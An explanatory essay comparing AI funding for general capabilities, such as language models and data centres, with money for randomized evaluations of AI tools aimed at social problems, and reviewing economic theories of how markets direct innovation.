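# How research funding incentives steer AI toward general capabilities rather than measurable social problems

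## What AI money pays for, and the terms needed to compare it

Companies, investors, governments and charities fund artificial intelligence (AI) research. Most of the money goes to systems that can do many things, especially large language models, and to the data centres that run them. These models learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions and write prose and code. Far less goes to AI tools built for one social problem, such as weak reading in primary schools, and to testing whether the problem shrank.

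Economists call the division of research effort among problems the direction of innovation, and they distinguish it from the total amount of research. A country can double its research budget without spending more on malaria. The idea that funding incentives steer AI towards general capabilities, and away from social problems where improvement is measurable, is a claim about direction. Checking it requires agreed terms and funding totals, but the published totals are hard to compare because they count different things.

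### The terms

General-capability research aims to make AI systems better across many tasks, whatever people later use them for. The standard example is training a larger language model. When a company pays for the chips, it cannot know whether customers will use the model to draft contracts or explain fractions, and the difference hardly matters to the company.

Impact-measured applied AI means AI tools that are aimed at a named social problem and tested for their effect on an outcome such as learning, health or income. A program that tutors fourteen-year-olds in algebra qualifies only if researchers have tested its effect on the pupils' exam scores. Testing how accurately it marks homework is not enough, because accurate marking may not help the pupils. This definition excludes much useful applied AI. Software that detects credit card fraud or books hospital appointments, for example, usually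 hasn't been tested for its effect on such outcomes.

Randomized evaluation is the best-known way of getting such evidence. It assigns a programme to some people or places by chance, so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme. Suppose an education ministry can afford the algebra tutor in 100 of its 200 schools. If a lottery picks the 100, the two groups of schools should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a gap in exam scores a year later comes from either the tutor or chance. Statisticians can work out how large a gap chance alone would plausibly produce, and that gap shrinks as the number of schools grows. If head teachers volunteer instead, the schools with the tutor will tend to be keener, and their pupils might have pulled ahead anyway. Researchers often report the gap as a standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the gap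 divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a four-point gain is an effect of 0.2 SD, which readers can compare with an effect measured on a different exam.

Letrus is an AI platform that gives Brazilian high school students quick feedback on their writing. Researchers from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a network based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has led over 2,500 evaluations of social programmes since 2003, found that it helped close the gap between public and private school students. Schools across Brazil are now adopting it, according to MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*.

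Four more terms come from the economics of innovation. Private return is what the funder or inventor earns from an innovation. Social return is what everyone gains from it, including the inventor. The two differ largely because of spillovers, which are benefits or harms from research that fall on people who did not pay for it. When a laboratory publishes a cheaper way to train a language model and a rival copies it, the rival's saving is a spillover. A pensioner's loss to a fraudster using a cloned voice is also a spillover. Appropriability is the share of the social return that the inventor captures as income.

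Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an estimate of part of the social return on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In early 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much money they would want in exchange for giving up all such tools for one month. The average answer was $125, which comes to $172 billion a year for about 115 million adult users, up from $112 billion a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the highest revenue of the AI companies Stanford HAI compares, were then earning at annual rates of about $25 billion and $19 billion from customers worldwide. Stanford HAI interprets the gap as a sign that society gains far more than the producers do, and cites William Nordhaus's 2004 finding that innovators have historically captured only about 3% of the social return on major technologies.

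The estimate has two weaknesses. The median user wanted only $11.40, so a minority of heavy users must account for most of the total, and users' own valuations leave out effects on other people. But even a much smaller figure would rule out dividing AI spending into selfish and public-spirited kinds. General-capability research can have a large social return through spillovers. A tutoring program built on a language model, for example, owes much of its ability to the money that trained the model. The distinction between such research and work on social problems is narrower and depends on whether anybody aimed at a particular problem and then measured the change in it.

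### Private money

Stanford HAI gives two totals for AI investment in 2025, and the larger includes the smaller. The larger, global corporate investment, was $581.7 billion, up 130% from 2024. It covers private financing, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes and public share offerings. Mergers and acquisitions account for $214.4 billion of it, and that money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners, who need not spend it on AI.

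Private investment, at $344.7 billion, is the closer measure of the money AI companies received to spend. It covers deals such as venture capital and private equity for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It more than doubled in a year, from $151.5 billion. Much of the money went to a few large deals. Of 5,505 investments in 2025, 28 were worth over $1 billion each, and OpenAI's $40 billion round was equal to more than a tenth of the year's total.

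The data firm Quid, which supplies these figures, also sorts the companies into 25 lines of business. The table shows some of them.

| Focus area of the companies | Private investment, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion |
| Internet of things | $14.6 billion |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.75 billion |
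| Pharmaceutical | $10.6 billion |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion |
| Energy management | $4.6 billion |
| Educational technology | $1.44 billion |

The top category mixes several things, and Stanford HAI advises readers to treat it as evidence of growing investment in the foundations of AI, not as a precise measure of any one component. The areas are also defined by market, so the $1.44 billion for educational technology went to companies that sell to schools and learners, whether or not they have ever tested a product's effect on exam scores. Private investment in measured AI in education is therefore at most $1.44 billion, and probably much less.

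The largest total is capital expenditure, a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of what the companies tell their investors, puts the 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion as of late October. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In January, the four planned to spend more than $640 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also puts their spending at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

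Little of this is research in the ordinary sense. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to forty years. Amazon's capital expenditure for the quarter was $78.7 billion, including $51.1 billion for AWS, its cloud business, which rents computers to banks, shops and hospitals as well as to AI laboratories.

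One company's spending on research computing is a narrower figure, and closer to the cost of general-capability research. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025. Roughly half of that, around $8 billion, went to research and development, and the rest to running finished models for customers. These figures exclude salaries.

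### Public money

The United States government spends much less. In its policy chapter, Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI spending from 2013 to 2024. Grants make up $15.9 billion, ordinary contracts $3.9 billion, and "Other Transaction Agreements", a more flexible type of federal deal, about $650 million. Spending has accelerated, with about $5.9 billion in 2024 alone. The series ends that year, so it excludes the Genesis Mission, which a presidential order launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI under the Department of Energy.

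A good deal of federal AI money comes from a health agency, which complicates the picture of a state that merely follows industry. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, gave about 42% of AI-related grant money in 2024, or some $2.1 billion. The National Science Foundation gave another 38%. The Department of Defense accounted for about three quarters of the $810 million that went through contracts and Other Transaction Agreements that year. Health grants are not necessarily impact-measured, since they can pay for a new way of reading scans as easily as for a trial of whether patients live longer, and the federal totals do not separate the two. The median AI grant over the period was $304,000.

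Figures for other governments are less complete. European countries committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom. That count excludes grants, and many of the contract values are ceilings that governments may never reach. Public sums are generally small, with China the main exception. Its state-run "guidance funds", which invest for both profit and national strategy, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This public money buys stakes in companies, and nothing in the estimate ties it to measured social outcomes.

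### Funds with a social purpose

Evidence for AI in Health, a $60 million programme that the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation announced in New Delhi in February 2026, is the clearest case of money for testing AI tools. It is the second investment from a $300 million global health research partnership that the three charities began in 2024. The first call for proposals, described in the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026), covers tools that help frontline health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia with triage, diagnosis and referral. The tools must already be past early development, so the money pays for testing whether they work, not for building them. The programme funds randomized trials, studies of how clinics put a tool into practice, economic analysis, and research on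 whether patients and staff trust it. Wellcome says health systems are unsure what to adopt because they lack evidence on how well AI tools perform in practice. The partners' announcement cites a count in which only four of 86 randomized trials of AI health tools took place in low- and middle-income countries.

J-PAL helps run that programme and also has its own, Project AI Evidence, which covers education, health, climate and jobs. The project has funded eight studies in its first round. In Kenya, researchers are working with the social enterprise EIDU, whose AI tool helps teachers find gaps in pupils' learning and adapt the day's lesson. A study in India, with the charity Pratham, involves a related tool. Researchers in Italy are working with the education ministry to test whether AI can reduce gender gaps in pupils' performance by addressing teachers' unconscious biases. Another study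 in Kenya follows job seekers who use a tool meant to identify skills they have overlooked. These studies are close to pure examples of impact-measured applied AI.

Unlike the other sums, the amount behind Project AI Evidence is not public. MIT News lists the backers without amounts: Google.org (Google's charitable arm), the foundation Community Jameel, the Canadian and British development agencies, Amazon Web Services through a collaboration agreement, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, whose grant is for studying generative AI at work. Google.org's contribution to measured AI therefore has no published figure to compare.

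The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a large stake in ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, works on a different scale. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience" and community programmes. Part of this is an early instalment of a $25 billion commitment, with no stated end date, to curing diseases and AI resilience. The foundation has since described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion.

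For now, most of that money falls outside the definition of impact-measured applied AI. The Alzheimer's programme pays for mapping how the disease develops, finding biological markers for it and personalizing treatment. It applies AI to a named social problem, but any measured effect on patients is years away. AI resilience covers biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on children, where Taylor does promise research and evaluation. The community money goes to American nonprofits as unrestricted grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the first $40.5 million of an initial $50 million fund went to 208 groups. A second $50 million went to 163 organizations in October 2026, an average of about $307,000 each. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says recipients may choose any AI tool or none. Letting them choose is a sensible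 way to help local charities, but it makes the effects of any one tool hard to measure.

The foundation could pay out much more. Wayan Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming*, values its 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion, based on the price in an August share sale. One billion dollars is 0.45% of that. American law requires many private foundations to distribute 5% of their assets a year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of its stake would be $11 billion, more than the $9 billion a year that Vota gives as the Gates Foundation's entire budget. Nearly all of this potential money exists because investors value general capabilities, so a fall in OpenAI's valuation would also shrink the foundation's assets.

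Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. It announced the fund in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, along with a separate $150 million fellowship programme for people early in their careers, which is not a research fund. Of all the new money, the research fund is the most committed to large experiments. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites large randomized trials, ambitious pilots and programme evaluations, mostly costing $5–30 million each, and excludes anything under $1 million. At those prices, the fund will pay for about seven to forty projects.

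But it will test more than AI tools. Its five priorities are the effect of AI on workers inside firms, help for people changing jobs, income support for people displaced by AI, ways of giving workers a stake in growth from AI, and public investment. Under these, a team could randomize how a firm introduces AI into its offices, or test AI-based legal aid and medical guidance for people who lack them, and both would be impact-measured applied AI. A team could also test reforms of unemployment insurance, a long-running unconditional income or a guaranteed-jobs scheme, which are policies for a world with AI but don't involve testing an AI tool.

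The Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* page lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which is separate from Anthropic's fund of the same amount. The partnership appears among projects that centre on health, education and agriculture, and the page does not divide the amount between building tools and testing them.

### Comparing the totals

The ratio of AI companies' $740 billion in capital expenditure to the testers' $60 million, about twelve thousand to one, is close to meaningless. Capital expenditure buys buildings and machines that firms will use for years, for online shopping and hospital records as well as for AI, and some of those machines will run the tools that health charities want to test. Adding private investment makes the comparison worse because it counts some dollars twice, as when an investor gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI rents computers from a cloud company, and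 the cloud company spends the rent on a new data centre.

The figures also cover different periods. The federal figure covers twelve years, the corporate figures each cover one calendar year, actual or planned, and a charity may take five years to pay out a commitment. The categories don't match either. Private investment includes thousands of applied companies, some of them working on medicine or energy, while Anthropic's fund includes studies of unemployment pay.

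Even with perfect accounts, spending far more on models and chips than on trials would not by itself be evidence of neglect, because testing is cheaper than building. A new language model can cost billions and serve everyone, while a trial of a tutoring program that runs on it might cost a few million. A planner who controlled the whole budget and wanted to do the most good would therefore still spend far more on models and chips. Evidence of neglect would be tools with a good chance of large measured benefits whose makers cannot get the money to test or deploy them.

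Some comparisons do hold, because both sides come from the same source or because the errors push in a known direction.

In Quid's 2025 figures, which use the same method throughout, companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received about 12 times as much private investment as medical and healthcare companies and about 100 times as much as educational technology companies. The health and education figures include many untested products, so the gap between general work and work with measured results must be wider, though nobody has calculated by how much.

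Stanford HAI's growth rate implies that private AI investment in the United States was about $110 billion in 2024, compared with $5.9 billion from the federal government, a ratio of roughly 19 to 1. Stanford HAI's chapter summary instead compares twelve years of federal money with private investment in 2025 alone, which makes the contrast starker but covers different periods. The 2024 ratio doesn't show how much of either sum went to measured projects.

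The closest available comparison sets the lowest reasonable estimate of spending on general-capability research against the most generous estimate for measured applied AI. The low estimate counts only the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025. The generous one counts all $60 million of Evidence for AI in Health, all $200 million of Anthropic's fund, the full $200 million of the Gates partnership with Anthropic and the whole $1 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, as if every dollar paid for tests of AI tools within one year. OpenAI's research computing is still more than five times as large. It is about 31 times as large as the two funds that exist mainly to pay for evaluation, which total $260 million. The budget of Project AI Evidence is missing from this comparison, but it would have to be in the billions to change the conclusion, and its first round paid for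 eight studies.

In absolute terms, 2026 has considerably weakened the claim that measured work gets little money, and it is out of date to say that the field has no serious money for trials. Between February and July, two new funds backed by four funders opened with $260 million, chiefly for evaluation. A team with a good design for a $10 million trial now has an obvious place to apply, provided the trial concerns work, income or public services. The new money is uneven across subjects. Health tools in poorer countries have a dedicated fund with a known budget, while tutoring and teaching tools depend mostly on Project AI Evidence and whatever share of the Gates partnership goes to testing.

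The change is small compared with the $193 billion rise in private AI investment in 2025, or the $80 billion or more that the four big technology companies added to their building plans between January and October 2026. Measured applied AI also receives little money compared with measured work that doesn't involve AI. Vota reports that Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, raised its 2026 allocation for programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. That money pays for delivering bed nets, malaria drugs for children, vitamin A and vaccination incentives, which already have evidence behind them, rather than for new experiments. Still, it is nearly four times the two AI evaluation funds combined, and it came from a single donor.

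## Why private investors pay for general capabilities

In 2025, private investors put about a hundred times as much money into companies working on AI infrastructure and models as into educational technology companies. This doesn't necessarily mean they are indifferent to schools, since investors compare what each project is likely to earn. Economists give several reasons why a general model might be a better investment than an algebra tutor. It has a larger market, its maker may keep more of the benefit or charge a higher markup, and rivals are racing to build it. Only some of these reasons point to a failure in how markets direct research. There is a serious argument that markets underfund general technologies too.

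### Market size

Most research costs are fixed. A company pays once to develop a drug or train a model, however many people end up buying it, so the same research earns more in a bigger market. Daron Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) reviews the evidence from medicine, where economists have tested this most thoroughly. Amy Finkelstein studied American policy changes that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a 1991 recommendation that doctors vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Clinical trials of those vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn studied the ageing of the baby boomers, which enlarged the market for some drugs and shrank it for others, and found that a 1% larger market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

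Investors measure a market by how much its customers can spend. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that markets allocate resources by ability to pay, which is often very unequal. Acemoglu cites evidence that medical research worldwide follows the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Similarly, breeders develop crops that resist the pests of the United States and other Western countries. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimate that research better aimed at conditions in poorer countries could raise world farm output by about 58%. By the same logic, a tool that saves lawyers an hour a day is a better business than one that teaches a million poor children to read, even if the second does more good.

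A general model can also serve many markets at once. Suppose there are ten possible uses for AI, each with an independent one-in-five chance of becoming a billion-dollar business and otherwise earning nothing. A company that builds a tool for one use has a 20% chance of success, while a company whose model can serve all ten has an 89% chance of at least one success, without having to guess in advance which use it will be. If one research programme can do the work of ten, society saves money too, so this advantage is not in itself a market failure.

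### Appropriability

A lawyer who drafts contracts faster with a chatbot notices the benefit within a day and renews the subscription. When a tutoring program teaches pupils algebra, the benefits arrive years later and go to the pupils, their future employers and the government, which collects more tax. The school that buys the program gets almost none of those benefits as income, and its budget limits what the developer can charge. The developer can't charge former pupils for their later gains either, so most of the program's social return never reaches whoever paid to build it.

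Rivals and users also capture some of the value that general models create. If the makers of language models and of tutoring programs kept the same small share of the value they create, this would reduce investment in both without favouring either. The direction of research depends on the ratio between the two shares. The examples of the lawyer and the pupil suggest that model makers keep the larger share, but these are only examples, and economists don't seem to have measured the two shares side by side.

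### Markups, and Acemoglu's two technologies

A markup is the amount by which a product's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. High markups reduce sales but make each sale more profitable, so they attract research. Acemoglu's model shows when this becomes a problem.

The model has two technologies and a fixed number of scientists, who can work on either. N₁ and N₂ stand for how advanced each technology is. A scientist who invents a new machine for technology 1 becomes its only seller and earns a profit of π₁, which depends on the size of the market, the price of inputs and the markup. Past discoveries also make new ones easier:

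growth in N₁ = η₁ × N₁^((1+δ)/2) × N₂^((1−δ)/2) × S₁

Here S₁ is the number of scientists working on technology 1 and η₁ is their productivity. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures path dependence. When δ is 0, scientists draw equally on the knowledge accumulated in both fields. As δ approaches 1, they rely more on their own field's past work, which makes it easier for the leading field to stay ahead.

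Scientists move towards whichever technology pays better, and they stop moving when the two pay the same:

η₁ × N₁^δ × π₁ = η₂ × N₂^δ × π₂

When technology 2 pulls ahead, its output becomes more plentiful and its price falls, which reduces profits there and sends scientists back to technology 1. But the larger stock of knowledge in technology 2 also makes further discoveries easier, which draws scientists in. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, or roughly how easily the economy can replace one technology's output with the other's. When δσ is below 1, the fall in prices has the stronger effect and both technologies get research. When δσ is above 1, almost any starting point leads all the scientists to work on one technology, which may be the worse one.

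Acemoglu then asks what a planner would do who controls where the scientists work but can't change prices. The planner's ratio of N₂ to N₁, divided by the market's ratio, is:

[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁)]^(σ/(1−δσ))

The μ terms are markups, and the τ terms are each technology's harms to bystanders relative to what it adds to output. If the result is 0.5, the market has made technology 2 twice as advanced, relative to technology 1, as it should be.

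Market size does not appear in this formula. It affects where scientists go and where the planner would send them in exactly the same way, so chasing a large market is efficient in this model. That conclusion depends on the model having a single representative household, whose spending measures everyone's benefit. Once rich and poor buyers differ, the earlier comparison between lawyers and children who can't read applies again.

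Acemoglu lists five ways the market can choose the wrong direction for technology. First, some technologies do harm or good that nobody pays for. Second, markups differ between technologies. Third, researchers follow fashions and can build reputations more easily in some fields than in others, and he gives the pursuit of human-level performance in AI as a possible example. Fourth, technologies affect inequality, which society may care about and sellers ignore. Fifth, firms can fail to coordinate, so they all stay with one approach while a better one goes unexplored. He estimates only the first two, because officials can measure a harm or a markup without guessing which technology will succeed.

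| | Automation | Health care | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology 2, which the market favours | Automation, against other industrial technology | Cures, against prevention | Fossil fuel, against clean |
| Path dependence (δ) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 1.69 | 1.10 | 2.73 |
| Source of the distortion | Lost wages, τ₂ = 0.07 | Markups, μ₁ = 0.46 and μ₂ = 1.70 | US carbon damage, τ₂ = 0.13 |
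| Planner's ratio divided by market's | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Welfare loss | 1% | 6% of health consumption | 3% |

In the health column, for example, preventive companies charge 46% above cost and curative ones 170%, so the formula's markup terms come to (0.46/1.70) × (2.70/1.46), or about 0.50. Raising that to the power of 1.10/(1−0.08), about 1.2, gives 0.43. Yervoy, a curative melanoma drug, cost $120,000 for a course that extended life by about four months.

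These estimates depend heavily on the inputs. If only half of workers lose wages when automation displaces them, the welfare loss from automation falls to 0.2%. If the energy calculation counts carbon damage worldwide, τ₂ rises to 0.94 and the planner would almost stop research on fossil fuel technology. If Acemoglu ignores markups in health care and counts years of healthy life gained per dollar instead, the ratio is 0.58 and the welfare loss is about 18%. He also had no data that sorted medical innovation into prevention and cure, so he based δ and σ for health on how research responds to the burden of different diseases. He calls the results suggestive, which seems right, since the direction of each distortion is more credible than its size.

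None of the three applications compares general AI with AI for social problems, and the markup on language models is hard to guess. Unlike ordinary software, a language model costs money each time someone uses it, which is why running models for customers took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025. Several companies also sell close substitutes. Investors may expect higher markups once weaker competitors drop out, but that is speculation. Of the four causes, markups have the least evidence behind them in AI.

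One of the studies Acemoglu cites applies fairly well to AI. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that fixed-term American patents steer companies towards treatments for late-stage cancer and away from prevention and early treatment. Prevention trials take longer, which leaves a company less time to sell without competition. A tutoring program whose benefit takes years to appear has the same disadvantage.

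Acemoglu has since applied the argument to AI. In the working paper *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) blame misaligned incentives for firms and developers, path dependence and a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" for what may be too little investment in AI that makes workers more skilled. A policy version from The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, says that leading firms see higher returns in technology that automates tasks. It adds that much current effort goes into automation and high-level general capabilities, but describes the evidence for this as anecdotal. These economists distinguish between replacing workers and helping them, which is different from distinguishing between general and measured work, because a general model can help a nurse and a carefully tested tool can replace one.

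### Racing

Even if inventors kept all the value they created, competition could still send too many of them after the same problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows this with two researchers and two problems, H and L. Solving H is worth zH and solving L is worth zL, where zH is larger than zL. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability p. Two working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is more than p but less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work.

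A planner puts both researchers on H only if the second one adds at least as much there as on L, which means that (q−p)zH is at least pzL. If competing researchers both work on H, each has an equal chance of getting there first and expects qzH/2, so each will choose H whenever qzH/2 is at least pzL. This condition is easier to meet, so competition puts both researchers on H in some cases where a planner would put one of them on L.

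Suppose one researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability p = 0.5, two working on the same problem solve it with probability q = 0.75, and solving problems H and L is worth zH = 100 and zL = 60. If the first researcher works on H, the second adds 0.25 × 100 = 25 in expected value by joining, or 0.5 × 60 = 30 by working on L. A planner would therefore assign them to different problems, for an expected total of 80. But a researcher who joins H expects to earn 37.5, compared with 30 on L, so both choose H and the expected total is 75. The second researcher earns 12.5 more on H than the 25 of new value they add, and that 12.5 comes out of the first researcher's expected winnings.

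A loss of five out of 80 is modest, but the loss becomes much larger when racing combines with poor appropriability. Suppose L is worth 150 to society, but whoever solves it captures only a tenth of that, while the solver of H still captures everything. A researcher who chooses L now expects to earn only 7.5, so both researchers stay on H and society still gets 75. Separating them would yield 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 125. One of them would move to L only if its solver captured at least half of its value. If the solvers of both problems captured a tenth, both researchers would crowd onto L instead, for a total of 112.5. Researchers race toward the problem that pays best, and appropriability strongly affects which problem that is.

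Time makes the crowding worse. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year will still be there next year, so a planner is in less of a hurry to solve it. A competitor hurries because somebody else would otherwise collect the reward. In a model with many research lines, where researchers can't move on once a problem is solved, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. They think the losses over time can be far larger. Patents don't help, since they give ownership of solutions and the losses arise because nobody owns the unsolved problems.

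Applying this to AI requires a judgement about q. If the leading laboratories are all training similar models on similar data, a second laboratory adds little to what the first would have achieved, and much of the spending is duplicated. If they are trying different approaches, q is close to 2p and little of the spending is wasted.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms make two opposite errors, racing toward easy inventions that are worth less and working on difficult inventions when they can capture more of the value. Patents and prizes may fail to correct either error, even if they produce the right total amount of research. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies can leave society worse off than no policy at all.

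*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) measures the effect of racing during the Covid-19 pandemic. It begins with an example in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6, and whichever comes second loses half its value because the first has already reduced the harm. Developing the vaccine first yields 13 in total, while developing the treatment first yields 11. But treatments are quicker to develop, and a company that expects many rivals cares more about being first. More money in a field attracts more companies, which makes the rush to quick projects worse.

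They then used data on the projects that hundreds of companies started between January and June 2020, mostly before large government subsidies arrived. They estimate that a planner would have had 74% more companies working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap came from companies expecting to capture too little of a vaccine's value. When the economists assumed that companies earned the full social value, the gap fell to 10.2%, which is due to racing.

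Training a leading AI model is expensive and difficult, and may turn out to be enormously valuable, so general capability looks more like Bryan and Lemus's second error than a "quick and less valuable" project. But it can be tested quickly. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, observes that AI can run through the software development cycle, including testing, thousands of times without any physical step, while new drugs and chips need physical tests. A laboratory can check a new model's coding ability in an afternoon, but it takes a school year to find out whether a tutor raises exam scores.

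Racing may also distort choices among general projects. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that markets can favour technologies that are profitable now over alternatives that will be useful later, because later innovations will replace today's, so the first inventor won't collect the benefit. On this view, too much money might go into the next version of today's language models even if AI research overall gets too little.

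### The case that general capabilities are underfunded too

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, which spread to many industries, keep improving for a long time, and make research in those industries more productive. A better chip makes it worthwhile to design a better hearing aid, and a better hearing aid increases the demand for chips. But each company collects only part of the value its improvements create for the other, so both invest less than would be best for them together, and improvements to both products arrive late.

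Language models fit the description well. The theory weakens a simple version of the complaint about AI funding, because it implies that a company training a general model also captures only part of the value it creates. But it doesn't justify the current division of money either. It predicts too little investment in both the general technology and its applications, and it can't show which shortfall is larger without numbers.

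Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, supply a way of getting numbers. They treat research fields as a network in which some fields feed others. Semiconductor research, for example, helps people who work on consumer electronics. In their simplified market, inventors ignore the help they give to other fields, so the share of scientists in each field equals the share of consumer spending on its products, β. A planner chooses these shares instead:

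(ρ/(ρ+λ)) × β′ × (I − Ω/(1+ρ/λ))⁻¹

The table Ω shows how much each field relies on knowledge from each of the others, and I is what that table would be if fields learned only from themselves. ρ is the planner's impatience, and λ is the size of each step of improvement, which also sets how soon the benefits to other fields arrive. The formula adds up a field's direct value to consumers, its value to the fields that use its discoveries, its value to the fields that use those fields' discoveries, and so on, with a discount at each step.

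In a hypothetical economy, consumers spend 20% of their money on general AI and 80% on teaching tools. Research on teaching tools draws half its knowledge from AI research and half from its own past, while AI research draws only on itself. The market leads 20% of scientists to work on AI. A planner would assign 47% with the values of ρ and λ that Liu and Ma use, and 77% if ρ is a fifth of λ. The share approaches 100% as ρ approaches zero. When ρ is low, someone who cares about education in the long run could want most researchers to work on general AI.

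Liu and Ma give AI tools that help other fields do research as an example of a technology consumers might never buy directly. In their simplified market, no scientists would work on such a technology. Real AI companies do sell products, so this extreme case doesn't apply to them.

There is good evidence that research fields build on one another. Using more than 36 million patents, Liu and Ma find that a field produces more patents after the fields it draws on have produced more, but not after the fields that draw on it have. They estimate that if the United States divided its research among fields as efficiently as Japan does, the gain would equal a rise in consumption of about 29%.

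The evidence that AI in particular is underfunded is weaker. Liu and Ma rank the 30 largest American technology classes from most overfunded to most underfunded, using data from 2010 to 2014. Wireless and other electronic communication is the most overfunded, and semiconductors are on the underfunded side. Computing, the class closest to AI, is eighth from the overfunded end, while agriculture is 26th. These data predate language models, and the computing class contains a great deal besides AI, but the ranking still counts against citing Liu and Ma in support of more AI spending.

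The argument may also be weaker for large companies. Liu and Ma find that countries where a few big firms hold most of the patents, such as Japan, tend to divide their research among fields better, and they suspect this is because firms like Samsung or Siemens benefit from their own discoveries in many fields. Similarly, a better AI model can improve Google's search engine, advertising, cloud business and office software, so Google collects some of the gains that a company selling only models would lose.

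The best way to spend research money also depends on the country. About 70% of the citations in American patents are to other American patents, but in most other countries the domestic share is well below half. Liu and Ma conclude that a country that relies on foreign knowledge should spend less on fields that other fields build on and more on products for its own consumers. The Kenyan or Brazilian government can use models that American and Chinese companies have already paid to develop, so it may do better to fund teaching tools, even if general capabilities are underfunded worldwide.

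Recent work on AI that speeds up AI research strengthens the case for general capabilities, at least in theory. Daily AI Brief's *AI Is Changing Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 working paper, co-written by the economist Anton Korinek, on when automated research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads in about six years to a growth singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit. Automating 13% of research in every sector would also be enough to cause a singularity. Korinek consults for Anthropic, as the summary discloses. If spillovers to the rest of the economy are anywhere near that large, the companies building general AI could capture only a small fraction of them.

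### Facts that would decide between the two readings

Both readings can be right if general capabilities and measured tools are both underfunded. A funder with one more dollar still has to choose between them, and several facts would help.

One open question is how far general AI research now raises output in other fields. Researchers could rebuild Liu and Ma's network with patents and papers from after 2022, when language models came into wide use. If medical and educational research drew heavily on AI, the planner would give AI a larger share. Researchers would then need to compare that share with what AI actually receives. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 alone, so the industry may no longer be short of money, as it was in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists work still to be done, including an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining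 acceleration, and surveys and field experiments inside the leading laboratories.

The size of the market's distortion also depends on whether general capabilities and measured tools are substitutes or complements. In all three of Acemoglu's applications, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, meaning the technologies are substitutes, as when a clean car replaces a dirty one. But a better language model makes a tutoring program more useful, and a proven tutoring program gives people a reason to pay for the model. If σ were 0.5, the same markups that gave a ratio of 0.43 in health care would give about 0.70, and the market would correct more of the distortion. Progress on models would also raise the returns to applications and draw researchers towards them.

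The outlook is most worrying if general capabilities and work on social problems compete for the same scientists and buyers, and if AI research builds mainly on its own past results. Acemoglu estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1.69 for automation. At that value, all research shifts to one technology once δ, the degree to which research builds on earlier work in its own field, passes 0.59. He estimated δ at 0.23, but AI systems that speed up AI research more than other research would raise it. The laboratories could measure by how much.

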